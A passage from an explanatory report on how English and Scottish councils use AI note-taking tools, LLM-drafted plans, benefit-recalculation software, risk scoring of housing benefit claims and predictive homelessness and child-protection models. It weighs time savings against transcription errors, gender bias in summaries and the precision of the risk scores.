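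The false record of suicidal thoughts comes from this study. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* gives other examples. One social worker often got "gibberish" in the transcript. Another had seen a child's file that contained the wrong names and a passage about somebody's cat, because a colleague hadn't proofread the draft. Several found the style too formal and academic. Bruff added that one social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

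None of the interviewees thought that errors were getting through in their own records, but some had seen them in colleagues' work. These accounts are compatible, because people can't count the errors they miss.

The same social workers were mostly enthusiastic, including some who had found serious mistakes. One said the tool had halved their workload, and another could see four times as many people in a month. Some had stopped working at weekends or were working normal hours for the first time in years, while others saved only two or three minutes here and there. Social workers also felt more present in conversations when they weren't taking notes, and some thought the tool captured things they would have forgotten. Neurodivergent staff found it particularly useful.

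Much of that variation comes from how long social workers spend checking drafts. Parker (2026) writes in *Scribe and prejudice?* that some spent a few minutes on a draft and others spent hours. Bruff described people who went through line by line and saved no time, and others who read quickly for glaring mistakes and pasted the text into the council's system. Both groups had been told to check the draft. The most careful users may therefore report the smallest savings, so a council that judges the tool by time saved will reward quick checking.

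Social workers accepted full responsibility for what they signed, in keeping with their professional ethics. Parker, an associate director at the institute, argues that this leaves them responsible for risks they can't assess, because they have no control over the underlying language model. A social worker can correct a wrong name but is unlikely to notice a slight, persistent bias across hundreds of summaries. The institute warned that social workers could face professional or legal consequences for errors introduced by the software. Bruff thought it unclear whether the social worker, the council or the company that built the model would be at fault for a wrong care decision based on such an error.

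The interviewees also disagreed about where the tools should be used. Some councils had banned them from statutory work, while Dumfries and Galloway began its pilot in adult support and protection, partly because the work there is statutory and complex. Some police forces had banned the tools from joint meetings with social workers and children. Some social workers would not record a person with paranoia or schizophrenia, or a child who had bad memories of police interviews. Bruff said that social workers lacked standard guidance from central government or councils on such questions. According to Lacey, councils were still asking for earlier national guidance in the summer of 2026.

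A study of this kind can establish that serious errors happen and that some reach official files, but it can't show how often, because the interviewees had chosen to use the tools or were responsible for buying them, the sample was small, and nobody compared the drafts with the recordings. The study also doesn't show that AI drafts are worse than what they replace. Parker accepts that a carefully used tool might produce records as good as or better than an overstretched social worker's own notes. That seems quite likely when the notes are written from memory two days after a visit. The missing evidence is a comparison of the errors in AI-drafted records and social workers' own records of the same visits.

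People who might be assessed with these tools tend to accept them if a person checks the result. In discussion sessions run by Nesta, 83% of 101 members of the public and 75% of 36 people receiving social care felt positive about Magic Notes, though inaccuracy was among their biggest worries. The people receiving care were also more likely than the public to question the accuracy of handwritten notes. At the webinar, Jed Meers described an experiment from *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman, Salter and colleagues, 2026). The team randomly gave carers in England one of three descriptions of a needs assessment: notes taken by hand, an AI summary that a social worker checked, or an AI summary with no mention of a check. Ratings fell sharply on almost every measure when no check was mentioned. With a check, the AI version scored higher than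 handwritten notes on transparency and on gathering enough information for a fair decision, but lower on privacy and on treating the person as more than a case.

### Gender bias in summaries of care records

Some experimental evidence supports Parker's worry about a slant that no single reader would notice. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tested whether language models summarise the same needs differently for men and women. The test used a standard called counterfactual fairness, which a model meets if changing only the person's gender does not change the range of outputs the model is likely to produce.

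A London council supplied real records on 3,046 older people receiving care, written between 2010 and 2020. Rickman extracted the passages in which social workers described a person's needs at assessment and kept the 2,030 that were at least 200 words long. He then removed duplicates, passages of more than 500 words, and any that would stop making sense if the person's gender were changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy or domestic violence.

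Llama 3, a language model from Meta, tidied the spelling and punctuation of each remaining passage and then rewrote it for the other gender. "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man", while the flat, the poor mobility and all other details stayed the same. Rickman kept only pairs with the same number of sentences and the same number of words in each sentence, apart from gendered words. That left 617 pairs, 361 originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5.

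Four models summarised both versions of every passage: Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, from 2024, and Meta's BART and Google's T5, from 2019. Language models vary from one run to the next, so a difference within one pair of summaries proves little. Rickman therefore had each model summarise each version six times with different length limits, which gave 29,616 summaries (617 × 2 × 4 × 6). He looked across the whole set for differences in emotional tone, the number of words on particular themes, and the frequency of individual words.

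Of the two newer models, Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure and Gemma showed the most. BART and T5 were in between, with differences in tone and in some individual words.

| Words about | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Llama 3, women | Llama 3, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

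Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. Each total comes from 3,702 summaries, so the physical health gap is roughly one extra word in every five or six summaries. Individual cases could still differ seriously, even with such a small average gap. One man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching woman's referred to "subsequent health complications". Gemma described men as "unable" to do something 373 times and women 276 times, and used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. It also tended to open women's summaries by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs"), whereas it opened men's by describing the man.

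Some of these differences should not matter to an officer who knows the law. Under the English eligibility rules, a woman who "requires assistance" with an outcome counts as unable to achieve it, as does a man described as "unable". Other differences would matter a great deal. In one pair of summaries, the man is unable to access the community, while the woman, despite poor mobility and memory, "is able to manage her daily activities". Using local services is one of the ten outcomes, so the two summaries could lead an officer to different decisions about the same person.

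Rickman also checked whether the models made up illnesses. He searched all 29,616 summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model named a condition that the original did not mention. Gemma's gap therefore came mainly from omitting women's conditions or describing them vaguely. The check would not have caught an invented remark or a false statement about what someone can do, but it suggests that councils should worry about omissions at least as much as hallucinations.

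The study is a limited guide to the tools councils use now. Rickman tested small models that could run on an ordinary graphics card, using short typed passages from one part of London, whereas council tools usually summarise long, untidy conversations. No care manager read the paired summaries and set a budget, so the effect on women's care is a reasonable inference that the study did not test. Rickman changed only gender and did not test the effects of ethnicity or disability.

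The results are also hard to match to products. When the study came out, it was unclear which models councils were using, according to LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care*. Nesta later established that Magic Notes mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o, along with Google's Gemini and other models, depending on the council. Rickman tested none of these. Gemma draws on the same research as Gemini, but models can differ as much as Gemma and Llama 3 did, so the results don't establish whether Gemini or GPT-4o has Gemma's bias. Llama 3's clean result may not hold for other tasks either, as Rickman cites a study that found more gender bias when the model summarised Wikipedia content.

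There appears to be no published replication on newer models. Rickman repeated the analysis on about 400 artificial case notes and got similar results, but with the same models. Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, tested GPT-4o in July 2024, but they had three experts judge its responses to deliberately challenging prompts about end-of-life care, which is a different task from summarising a record. A later commentary, *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, attributes Rickman's result to one model's training and not to an unavoidable feature of the technology, which seems right. But it also describes Gemma as recasting women's physical problems as emotional sensitivity and anxiety, which Rickman's figures don't support. Gemma mentioned mental health more often for men, while BART used "emotional" more for women and "anxious"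 more for men.

Rickman has published the code, so the experiment would not be difficult to repeat. A supplier or council could run it on each new model before switching, using the council's own templates. GPT-4o is already an old model, and a single test at procurement is weak evidence about whichever model is writing assessments two years later.

### What Swindon and Somerset measured

There is much more evidence on time. Swindon tried Magic Notes between April and July 2024 with 19 social workers and one support officer, across 184 meetings. Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* (2024) reports that time spent compiling assessments and case notes fell by 63%. The time needed to write up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to one and a half, and the conversation went from 90 minutes to 35.

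Socitm's *Magic Notes for adult social care* says the council measured this itself, by recording how long tasks took beforehand and surveying staff. Beam's *Swindon Borough Council's experience of giving time back to social workers* calls the evaluation independent. It may have been independent of Beam, but the council was assessing its own project and later signed a new six-month contract. The council's announcement gives no figures for accuracy or for what happened to the people assessed.

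The fall of two and a half hours in write-up time is too large to dismiss as enthusiasm, even with only 20 staff and no comparison group. The shorter conversation is harder to interpret. Total time per assessment fell by 205 minutes, from 330 to 125, and 55 of those minutes, more than a quarter, came from spending less time talking to the resident. Swindon presented the shorter conversation as a benefit, but in the same announcement it praised the tool for giving social workers more time for the people they support.

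Some of the 55 minutes was probably time that social workers used to spend writing while the resident waited. Morgan said some staff in Dumfries and Galloway estimated that they lost 30% to 40% of certain complex meetings to note-taking. But removing 40% of a 90-minute conversation would leave 54 minutes, not 35. Social workers may have become more focused, or they may have asked fewer questions. If Jean needs an hour before she will mention the toilet, a 35-minute visit could produce an accurate record that still misses her need. Finding out which happened in Swindon would require comparing the needs identified and support given during the trial with those for similar people assessed before it.

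Somerset's pilot involved 20 staff in children's social care and its business support team. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* reports that staff submitted assessments and reports 65% faster and spent 46% less time on administration each week. Practitioners reported saving about 11 hours a week and business support staff 5 hours. The council published these results in September 2025 as it rolled the tool out, without any measure of accuracy or of outcomes for children. If 11 hours is 46% of a practitioner's weekly administration, the total would be about 24 hours, not far from the 29 hours in the national survey.

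Other councils have reported similar time savings. At Kingston, social workers completed case notes and assessments 50% to 60% faster, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Coram gives the same savings alongside its 96% accuracy figure, so both accounts probably describe the same pilot, which is unusual in having an accuracy figure. In Dumfries and Galloway, the pilot team saved up to nine hours a week on average, although only about 300 of the 1,100 staff trained since then use the tool regularly. Morgan made the training compulsory but left use of the tool optional, so that staff could gain confidence by watching colleagues.

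Rob Procter and Stanislav Zhydkov of the Alan Turing Institute examined more than time savings in an evaluation commissioned by Beam. They analysed usage and feedback from 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden between April and September 2024 and interviewed 11 of them in depth. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5 on average, Community Care reported. The interviewees described better conversations and supervision, but also misspelt names, repetition, and details that nobody had discussed. One said colleagues had found that the tool missed information when a meeting covered several clients. These observations are useful because they come from people who knew the cases, but, as with chat assistants, user satisfaction does not measure accuracy.

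Together, these results make it very likely that the tools save many social workers a lot of time. How much residents benefit depends on how councils use that time. Morgan refused to treat the saving as a reason to give staff more cases. One manager in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study wanted to test whether social workers could go from one home visit a day to two. A second visit could shorten someone's wait for an assessment, but it could also use up the time social workers need to check what the software wrote.

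### Drafts that become legal documents

Drafting errors are more serious in education, health and care plans, because the Children and Families Act 2014 requires the council to secure the special educational provision that the final plan specifies. In England, these plans set out the support for a child or young person with special educational needs who requires more than a school normally provides. An officer writes the plan by combining advice from the school, an educational psychologist, health staff and others with the family's views, and some councils now use a language model for the first draft. If a therapist recommends one hour of speech therapy a week and the draft changes this to "regular access to speech therapy", the change is easy to overlook in a long document, but the parents would struggle to use the new wording to insist on the hour. Because the model works from written reports,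 hearing errors are rare, and omissions and softened wording are the greater concern. The council must send parents the draft and allow at least 15 days for comments, and parents can appeal to a tribunal over the provision in the final plan. To spot the missing hour, though, they would need to compare the draft with the therapist's report line by line.

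## Automatic processing and risk scoring of benefit claims

Benefits software often changes what a resident pays before any officer has seen the case, whereas an officer has a chance to read an AI-drafted care assessment before it takes effect. Other benefits software doesn't change the amount but influences who has to prove their circumstances, and how thoroughly. Most of these programs are older and simpler than the language models behind chat assistants.

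### Recalculating council tax reduction

When someone claims Universal Credit, DWP asks whether they also want help with council tax. If they do, it sends their details to the council, according to Policy in Practice, a company that analyses benefits data for councils. DWP sends more records when the person's circumstances or earnings change. It works out Universal Credit monthly, so a shop worker with irregular hours can generate a new record every month. Councils receive tens of thousands of these records each week, and sometimes each day, according to a University of Bath report, *Council tax reduction and Universal Credit*.

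Benefits officers could not read every record, so many councils use software to process them. It first discards duplicates and records that don't affect council tax reduction. It then matches each remaining record to a claim, applies the council's scheme to the new income figure and saves the new award. The council's system then generates a new bill and resets the instalments. Records that the software can't handle go on a list for an officer.

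Suppliers report that most records never reach that list. Liberata's *82% Automation of Universal Credit Claims* reports an 82% automation rate for South Ayrshire, while its *Universal Credit Automation* advertises "touchless" processing of up to 91% of changes. DigiStaff's *Service definition document* (2026) puts the company's own rate at about 90%, though this depends on the rules each council sets. Anglia Revenues Partnership, which runs benefits for five councils in the east of England, began automating these records in November 2019, according to Capita's *Using automation technologies to simplify council tax support*.

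These are marketing figures, and they depend heavily on what the suppliers count. Suppose that 500 of every 1,000 records change nothing and the software clears all of them. An overall rate of 82% would then mean it handled 320 of the 500 records that did change an award, or 64%. Software alone would still be making nearly two thirds of the changes to people's bills.

The software is rule-based, so its results depend on the council's scheme. About two thirds of English councils had a traditional scheme in 2024/25, in which the reduction falls as income rises, often by 20p for each extra £1. At that rate, if the shop worker's income goes up by 50p a month, her reduction falls by 10p a month. One informant told the Bath researchers that a 50p change in Universal Credit would produce a new award, and that some people had 12 changes in a year. Another described people receiving 11 new council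 tax bills. Each recalculation can push back the instalment dates and interrupt a repayment plan, so someone trying to clear a debt may not know what to pay or when.

Some councils now ignore very small changes or review each award only every few months. Others have moved to income bands. Cambridge has used a simple table of monthly earnings for working-age people on Universal Credit since April 2020, and gets the earnings figure directly from DWP, according to Cambridge City Council's *Council Tax Reduction for Universal Credit recipients*. Bands greatly reduce the number of new bills, but an extra £1 of earnings can move someone into the next band and cost them much more than £1.

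A wrong earnings figure from DWP will produce a wrong bill. A council can limit this risk by having an officer check unusually large changes, but it then gets less of the automation it is paying for. There appears to be no published error rate for automatic recalculation.

Automation can also help people who would otherwise get nothing. Rother District Council proposed applying Universal Credit data to council tax bills automatically because some residents did not realise they had to make a separate claim, and others waited a long time for their reduction. DigiStaff's software can create a new claim when a Universal Credit decision arrives for someone who does not already have a claim. Having an officer check every case by hand would protect some people from errors but make others wait.

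### DWP's data and automated decisions

Wigan Council's AI policy appears to rule out much of this. In it, the council tells staff that DWP, the tax authority HMRC and the Home Office all prohibit councils from using their data, or anything derived from it, in automated decision-making. A new council tax reduction award that no officer has seen uses DWP data and looks very much like an automated decision.

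DWP sets its terms in a memorandum of understanding with councils. Councils have good reason to follow it, because in 2023 the government threatened to suspend access to DWP data for those that did not sign a revised version, as Peters (2023) reported in *'Devastating implications' warning over data threat*. Outsiders cannot easily find out what such documents contain. In *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates freedom of information and data protection, ruled that DWP could refuse a request for a data-sharing memorandum with councils because disclosure could hamper the prevention or detection of crime. Rowlands (2025), in *How councils can make the most of Universal Credit data*, discusses the 2025 memorandum without mentioning a ban on automated decisions, but he mainly covers how long councils may keep the data.

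DWP's other guidance suggests that the ban is narrower than Wigan's one-sentence summary implies. In *LA Welfare Direct 2/2026* (2026), DWP tells councils how to request April's new benefit amounts from one of its data interfaces, and warns that adding a percentage to the old amounts may produce incorrect awards. It also lets councils spend housing benefit funding on software and requires any "robotics" to follow DWP policy, which would make little sense if DWP banned all automation. Liberata sells its product through the government's purchasing framework, and DWP almost certainly knows about the practice, which councils have followed since at least 2019.

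DWP probably accepts recalculation under fixed rules as routine administration, and the ban probably covers software that does something closer to judgement, such as refusing an application on the basis of a score. The sentence in Wigan's policy fits this reading because it comes from a passage about restrictions on AI tools. But the memorandum may forbid automatic recalculation, with DWP tolerating it anyway. Publishing the relevant clause would settle the question, and that clause alone seems unlikely to help anyone commit fraud.

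### Risk-based verification

Before paying housing benefit, a council normally asks for evidence such as payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement. Under risk-based verification, a risk score determines how much evidence an applicant has to supply. DWP gave all councils the option of using this approach from April 2012, according to its *Local Authority Insight Survey*. Most councils that used it bought a scoring tool from a supplier, though a few scored claims by hand.

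The software runs the answers on the application form through a model and places the claim in a low, medium or high risk band. *Inside the UK's Poverty Panopticon*, an investigation by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch, reports that the inputs to a model made by the data company Xantura include age, gender, number of children, whether the applicant has a partner, council tax band, sick pay and previous claims. The model also uses postcode profiles from the Office for National Statistics, with names such as "Ethnicity Central". These profiles can carry some information about ethnicity even if the model does not ask for it. The supplier chooses the weight of each factor and keeps it secret.

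Big Brother Watch (2021) reported that DWP set targets of 25% of claims in the medium band and 20% in the high band, leaving 55% in the low band. It also obtained descriptions of typical claimants that Xantura had given to councils.

| Band | Target share | Typical claimant in Xantura's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 55% | Single man under 25, not working, little capital |
| Medium | 25% | Couple aged 45 to 64 with children up to 10; more likely than average to have over £6,000 in savings |
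| High | 20% | Couple aged 35 to 54, not working or working part-time, with some other income and often a previous claim |

The profiles mention council tax benefit, which ended in 2013, so they are probably more than a decade old. Some of the pattern makes sense, because a couple with part-time wages and another source of income have more figures to get wrong than a single man whose only income is a benefit. But a couple who fill in the form correctly will still face the checks for their band.

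A council may accept copies of documents from claimants scored as low risk. It requires originals from those with higher scores, and sometimes phones them or visits them at home. When DWP surveyed councils in late 2012, 21 of the 30 using these schemes said they visited high-risk claimants at home, and 21 said they carried out more document checks.

Because of these targets, a claim's risk band depends on how it compares with other claims. A council that aims to put 20% of claims in the high band will do so whether 5% or 30% of its applicants have made a mistake. An applicant can therefore be rated "high risk" and still be very likely to have claimed correctly.

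According to Big Brother Watch, officers can raise a claim's risk score in some circumstances but can't lower one that looks wrong. One argument for this rule is that officers might otherwise relax the checks to help a friend or clear a backlog. But it also means that the score effectively sets the minimum evidence a housing benefit claimant must supply. An officer who has known the claimant for years and can see that the claim is simple could ask for more evidence but not less.

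The evidence that the schemes work is weak. In the 2012 survey, 16 of the 30 councils thought their scheme had reduced fraud and error, while 12 said it was too early to tell. These were opinions, and most of the schemes were less than a year old. One dissatisfied council said it did not know what profile the supplier was using to find risk.

### How many councils scored applications

The 30 councils in DWP's survey were 14% of the 209 that answered. Big Brother Watch reported that by July 2021 over 50 councils were using risk-based verification and about 30 had dropped it in the previous four years, a total of about 80. That fits *Apparent profiling of benefit claimants sparks privacy concerns*, a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, which reported that about a quarter of just over 300 councils and council-owned housing associations had used such algorithms in recent years. Big Brother Watch's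 later claim that one in three councils once used risk-based verification is higher, perhaps because it includes some that stopped earlier.

Councils stopped at least partly because of money. Some reported in documents that the software had "yet to realise most of its predicted financial efficiencies". The move to Universal Credit probably weakened the case further, because a council with fewer new housing benefit claims has fewer checks that the software could save. There appears to be no count after 2021, so the number of councils still scoring applications is unknown.

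Big Brother Watch estimated in 2021 that councils had scored 540,000 applicants. It counted everyone who received housing benefit in areas with a scheme, some of whom may have applied before the scheme began, but it left out people who claimed help only with council tax.

One woman in Brent discovered her medium score only by making a formal request for her data. She had once had to go through her bank statements line by line with an assessor, which made her "feel like a criminal". She suspected the score was the reason but could not be sure. Someone who receives an ordinary letter asking for three months of statements cannot tell whether every applicant gets the same letter.

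### A central model for housing benefit reviews

Risk-based verification applies when someone makes a claim, while DWP's Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative deals with claims that councils are already paying. A claimant may get a pay rise, reach pension age or have a grown-up child move out, and forget to tell the council. DWP supplies councils with scores from a model that estimates how likely each claim is to have had such a change.

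DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative re-launch* (2020) describes how the scheme first worked. From autumn 2020, each council received a monthly file that ranked all its live housing benefit claims by risk score. DWP marked the 400,000 highest-scoring claims in the country and divided them among councils, then paid for up to 200,000 reviews over the next six months. It told councils to follow its scores rather than their own signs of risk. Councils could opt out that year, but not from 2021/22.

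For each review, an officer looks at all the details and evidence on the claim, asks the claimant for up-to-date evidence, checks other data and recalculates the award. DWP paid £21.43 per review, assuming each would take 57 minutes, although councils in its pilot had reported an average of 24 minutes. The higher figure allowed for complicated cases, debt collection and appeals.

The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) reports that the model weighs characteristics such as age, gender, number of children and type of tenancy. The model uses neither AI nor machine learning, according to the newspaper, but claimants would face the same review if it did.

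DWP justified the national programme with a 2019 pilot in 16 councils, where 64% of reviews of high-risk claims and 22% of reviews of medium-risk claims changed the award. Big Brother Watch obtained the full programme's results under freedom of information law and published them with the Guardian in June 2024. In the full programme, 37% of reviews changed the award in 2020/21, 34% in 2021/22 and 37% in 2022/23, little more than half the pilot's rate for high-risk claims.

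Sources report these results differently. Big Brother Watch's *Poverty Panopticon* page gives the pilot figure as 68% and describes the errors as overpayments. DWP's own figure is 64%, and it counts any change in entitlement, which could include people who were getting too little. Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) uses "2 out of every 3", which is close to both.

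The headline figure of 200,000 is probably also misleading, because it is too low. According to Big Brother Watch's fuller account, almost 380,000 people receiving the right amount were reviewed over the three years, about 200,000 more than expected. If those 380,000 were 64% of everyone reviewed, there were about 594,000 reviews. At the pilot's success rate of 64%, about 214,000 of them would still have found nothing, so the excess was about 166,000. A success rate of 68% gives an excess of 190,000, close to the published figure. The Guardian's estimate of £4.4 million spent on fruitless checks also seems to cover only the excess, since £4.4 million pays for about 205,000 reviews at £21.43 each. All 380,000 would have cost about £8.1 million.

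DWP told the Guardian that it could not comment before the 2024 general election. In The Independent's *Council threatens to evict woman after wrongly axing housing benefit*, it said that the scheme is a tool to help councils keep claims correct, and that councils carry out the reviews and decide what people receive. Councils do decide the award, but this is a weak answer to criticism of how claims are selected, because DWP built the model, set the cutoff at 400,000 and told councils to follow the model's scores.

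The results may have fallen short for several reasons. The 16 pilot councils may have been unusual, or the pilot's high-risk group may have been smaller and more carefully chosen than the 400,000. The pandemic changed people's incomes, and claims were moving to Universal Credit. Councils may also have reviewed the same people more than once and found less each time. The published figures can't show which reasons mattered most.

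### Why most flagged claims can be correct

A model can be good at finding errors and still flag mostly correct claims. Suppose a council has 10,000 housing benefit claims, of which 10% are wrong. A model flags 60% of the wrong claims and only 10% of the correct ones. It will flag 600 wrong claims, but because there are nine times as many correct claims, it will also flag 900 of those. Only 40% of the flagged claims are wrong. In general,

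share of flagged claims that are wrong = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (the share of all claims that are wrong), s is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, and f is the share of correct claims that it flags. The table shows the effect of changing only the base rate.

| | 10% of claims wrong | 25% of claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 600 of 1,000 | 1,500 of 2,500 |
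| Correct claims flagged | 900 of 9,000 | 750 of 7,500 |
| All claims flagged | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| Share of flagged claims that are wrong | 40% | 67% |

These numbers are invented, but the results are close to the 37% in the programme and the 64% in the pilot. A lower base rate could therefore have caused a fall of that size even if the model had not become worse at telling wrong claims from correct ones. DWP's method would make the problem worse because it marked a fixed number of claims. As errors became rarer or the caseload shrank, more of the 400,000 marked claims would have nothing to correct.

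The example also shows that a model can be useful even if two thirds of the claims it flags are correct. If the council reviewed 1,500 claims at random, it would find about 150 errors, a quarter of what the model finds. To judge DWP's model properly, someone would have to review a random sample of claims from the same year and compare the results. The closest available comparison is the pilot, in which 22% of medium-risk claims needed changing. If that rate still held, high-risk claims were about 1.7 times as likely to need changing as medium-risk ones (37 ÷ 22), compared with 2.9 times in the pilot. The model would still be useful, but its results would be much weaker than those DWP used to justify the programme.

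### From high-risk claims to all pensioners

In *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy Initiative for the financial year ending March 2026* (2025), DWP dropped the requirement to follow the model's risk order, because most working-age claimants had moved to Universal Credit and the remaining standard claims came mainly from pensioners. It funded 368,104 reviews for that year. In June 2026, DWP added a further circular on the closure of working-age housing benefit.

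For 2026/27, councils in England, Scotland and Wales are to review all their standard pension-age claims, except for a small group from people who receive only the savings element of Pension Credit. Standard claims are those where the council works out the award from the person's own income, rather than relying on another means-tested benefit. DWP's *Housing Benefit Award Accuracy initiative for the financial year ending March 2027* (2026) sets the payment at £30.13 per review, so the total funding of about £10.3 million covers roughly 342,000 reviews.

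DWP still sends the monthly file with a score for every claim. Councils can use the scores or local knowledge to decide whom to review first, but they are supposed to reach everyone by the end of March 2027. For Universal Credit, which councils do not control, DWP is instead testing a machine learning model to choose claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. The article cites research that only 21% of existing reviews find a payment error.

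Reviewing everyone is fairer in one sense, since nobody faces extra checks because of their age or tenancy. It also finds errors that a model would miss. In the invented council with a 10% error rate, the model left 400 of the 1,000 wrong claims unreviewed. But finding those 400 would mean reviewing another 8,500 claims, 8,100 of which were correct.

The change makes the scheme's records harder to interpret. DWP tells councils to log all these reviews as a "High Risk Score Case Referral", even when they chose the claim by other means. If Jean's award depends on her own income, her file could carry that label simply because she is a pensioner who pays rent. Anyone who later uses these records to measure the model's accuracy will also struggle to tell which claims it picked.

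### The cost of a review and the errors it finds

For someone like Jean, a review starts with a letter. Test Valley Borough Council's *The Housing Benefit Award Accuracy* reassures claimants that being selected does not mean they are under suspicion, but warns that the council will suspend the claim of anyone who doesn't complete the review within a month. If Jean is back in hospital when the letter arrives, she could lose her housing benefit even though her income and rent haven't changed. Sending the evidence usually restores a suspended claim, but the rent is still due in the meantime.

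Thousands of people have had their housing benefit suspended or ended because they did not respond to a review in time, according to Big Brother Watch. Some will have moved away or known they were no longer entitled, and others will have missed the letter or been unable to find the documents. The available figures don't separate these groups. An ICO inquiry of 11 councils found no evidence that such systems harmed claimants, the Guardian reported.

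The worst outcome in the published accounts is in Wandsworth. In July 2021, the council stopped the housing benefit of a woman whom the Independent calls Maya, and she built up about £20,000 in rent arrears. The council then went to court to evict her, and twice sent her notices while her young child was in intensive care. Within two days of her lawyers threatening a judicial review, the council accepted that it had acted unlawfully, and paid her £19,281.06. Her lawyers think DWP's model probably flagged her claim. DWP said it lacked the information to check, and the council blamed an administrative error. The case is therefore weak evidence about the model, although it shows how much damage a wrongly stopped benefit can do.

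The programme did save public money, even in its worst year, 2021/22. Each pound spent on reviews that year saved £2.71, according to DWP figures reported by the Guardian. At £21.43 per review, that is about £58 saved for each person reviewed, or £171 for each award that changed. Finding an overpayment early can also help the claimant, because councils can ask for the money back. Someone overpaid by £10 a week would owe £260 after six months, compared with £1,040 after two years.

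Those savings don't account for the burden on claimants. At a 37% success rate, about 1.7 people are reviewed with no change to their award for each person whose award changes (63 ÷ 37). Most of those whose award stays the same probably lose a few hours and some sleep. That burden might be justified if reviews prevent large debts, but less so if many of the changes are worth only a pound or two a week. A proper assessment would require DWP to publish the size of the changes and the number of people whose benefit stopped although they were entitled to it.

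It would also need to show how many awards went up. A pensioner whose private pension has fallen, or whose rent has risen, may be receiving too little, and a review could be the first time anyone notices. Councils already record underpayments in the data they send to DWP. Since April 2026, DWP has paid them an extra £2.68 per review to tell claimants the result, even when nothing changes, and to keep their public information up to date.

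But DWP compares councils by the value of the weekly reductions they make in housing benefit, using an indicator launched in 2020 and described in its *Housing Benefit operational information performance support and engagement* (2025). An officer who finds that Jean has been getting £10 a week too little corrects an error just as much as one who finds an overpayment, but only finding the overpayment improves the council's score.

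## Models that predict which households will need help

Some councils also use models to search residents' records for people who may soon lose their home or fall into serious debt, and for children who may soon come to harm. If a model works, the council can offer help months before anyone asks for it. Errors can lead the council to send staff to families who don't need help or to miss families who do, and the missed families are much harder to notice.

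### From separate records to a phone call

A council usually keeps its records on a household in several places. The housing team knows about rent arrears, the tax office about council tax debt, and social workers about any earlier contact with the family. Each of these may look minor on its own.

In 2025 Barking and Dagenham, Newham, Stockport and Test Valley tested a model that combines such records to predict homelessness. The Centre for Homelessness Impact's *How a predictive model can help end homelessness* (2025) explains that software at the council first replaces names and other identifying details with a pseudonym. It then passes the records to Xantura, the company that also made risk scores for benefit claims. Xantura's model, trained on past cases, checks current residents' records for circumstances that tend to come before homelessness. The council then reattaches the names so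 that an officer can ring the residents identified.

The data covers everyone living in the area. MHCLG's *Homelessness and rough sleeping* (2024), the project's privacy notice, lists rent and council tax arrears, housing benefit overpayments, Universal Credit data and social care risk factors, along with domestic violence and youth offending records where a council has them. It also lists ethnicity, sexuality and disability, although the Centre for Homelessness Impact says the model excluded protected characteristics. Both statements are probably right, because the evaluators need those details to check whether the calls help some groups more than others. Other records, such as social care data, can still be a sign of a disability.

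A simple model of this type, with invented weights, might be

z = −4 + 1.2 × rent arrears + 0.8 × council tax debt + 1.5 × previous homelessness

chance of homelessness = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

where each item is 1 if the council has a record of it and 0 if not. A household with all three has z = −0.5 and a 38% chance. Suppose Jean Ellis is behind with her rent as well as her council tax. She rents privately, so the council may have no record of what she owes her landlord, and the model gives her 4%. If it knew about the rent, it would give her 12%. Real models use far more information. Arundel (2025), in *Can we predict and prevent homelessness?*, cites a Los Angeles study in which a model needed about 50 items to perform acceptably and 150 to 200 to perform at its best.

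In Barking and Dagenham, officers called community navigators ring people on the list and discuss what they need, without having to interpret the formula. They might reschedule a debt or arrange other support. The model predicts homelessness up to nine months ahead, whereas councils' legal duty to prevent it generally applies when someone is within 56 days of becoming homeless.

Each council expected a list of about 500 people. Newham has many more residents than Test Valley, so a list of that length goes further down the risk ranking in Test Valley. A household in Test Valley could therefore get a call when a household with the same score in Newham does not.

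### Precision, recall and the 2020 study

The best-known UK test of such models took place in children's social care. What Works for Children's Social Care, a research organisation, worked with four English councils for 18 months and published its results in September 2020. Each council chose two outcomes to predict, such as whether a child would go on a child protection plan or into care within a year of someone first contacting the council.

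In *Machine learning in children's services* (Clayton, Sanders and colleagues, 2021), researchers trained models on three to seven years of records, then tested them on other cases whose outcomes were known. They tried four designs for each of eight outcomes, to test whether text from social workers' reports improved the predictions and whether models trained only on older cases still worked. Before starting, they set a minimum score of 0.65 for success. None of the 24 models reached it. Four designs for eight outcomes would make 32 models, so the team may not have counted or completed every combination.

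Precision and recall show what went wrong. Precision is the share of flagged children who are really at risk. The equivalent figure for housing benefit was 37%, the share of reviewed claims that needed changing. Recall is the share of all at-risk children whom the model flags.

On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk (a recall of 20%), and six out of ten children they flagged were not at risk (a precision of 40%), according to Community Care's *'No evidence' machine learning works well in children's social care, study finds*. For seven of the eight outcomes, between 2% and 7% of cases were at risk. The table applies the average results to 1,000 children, 5% of whom go on to experience the outcome.

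| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 935 | 975 |
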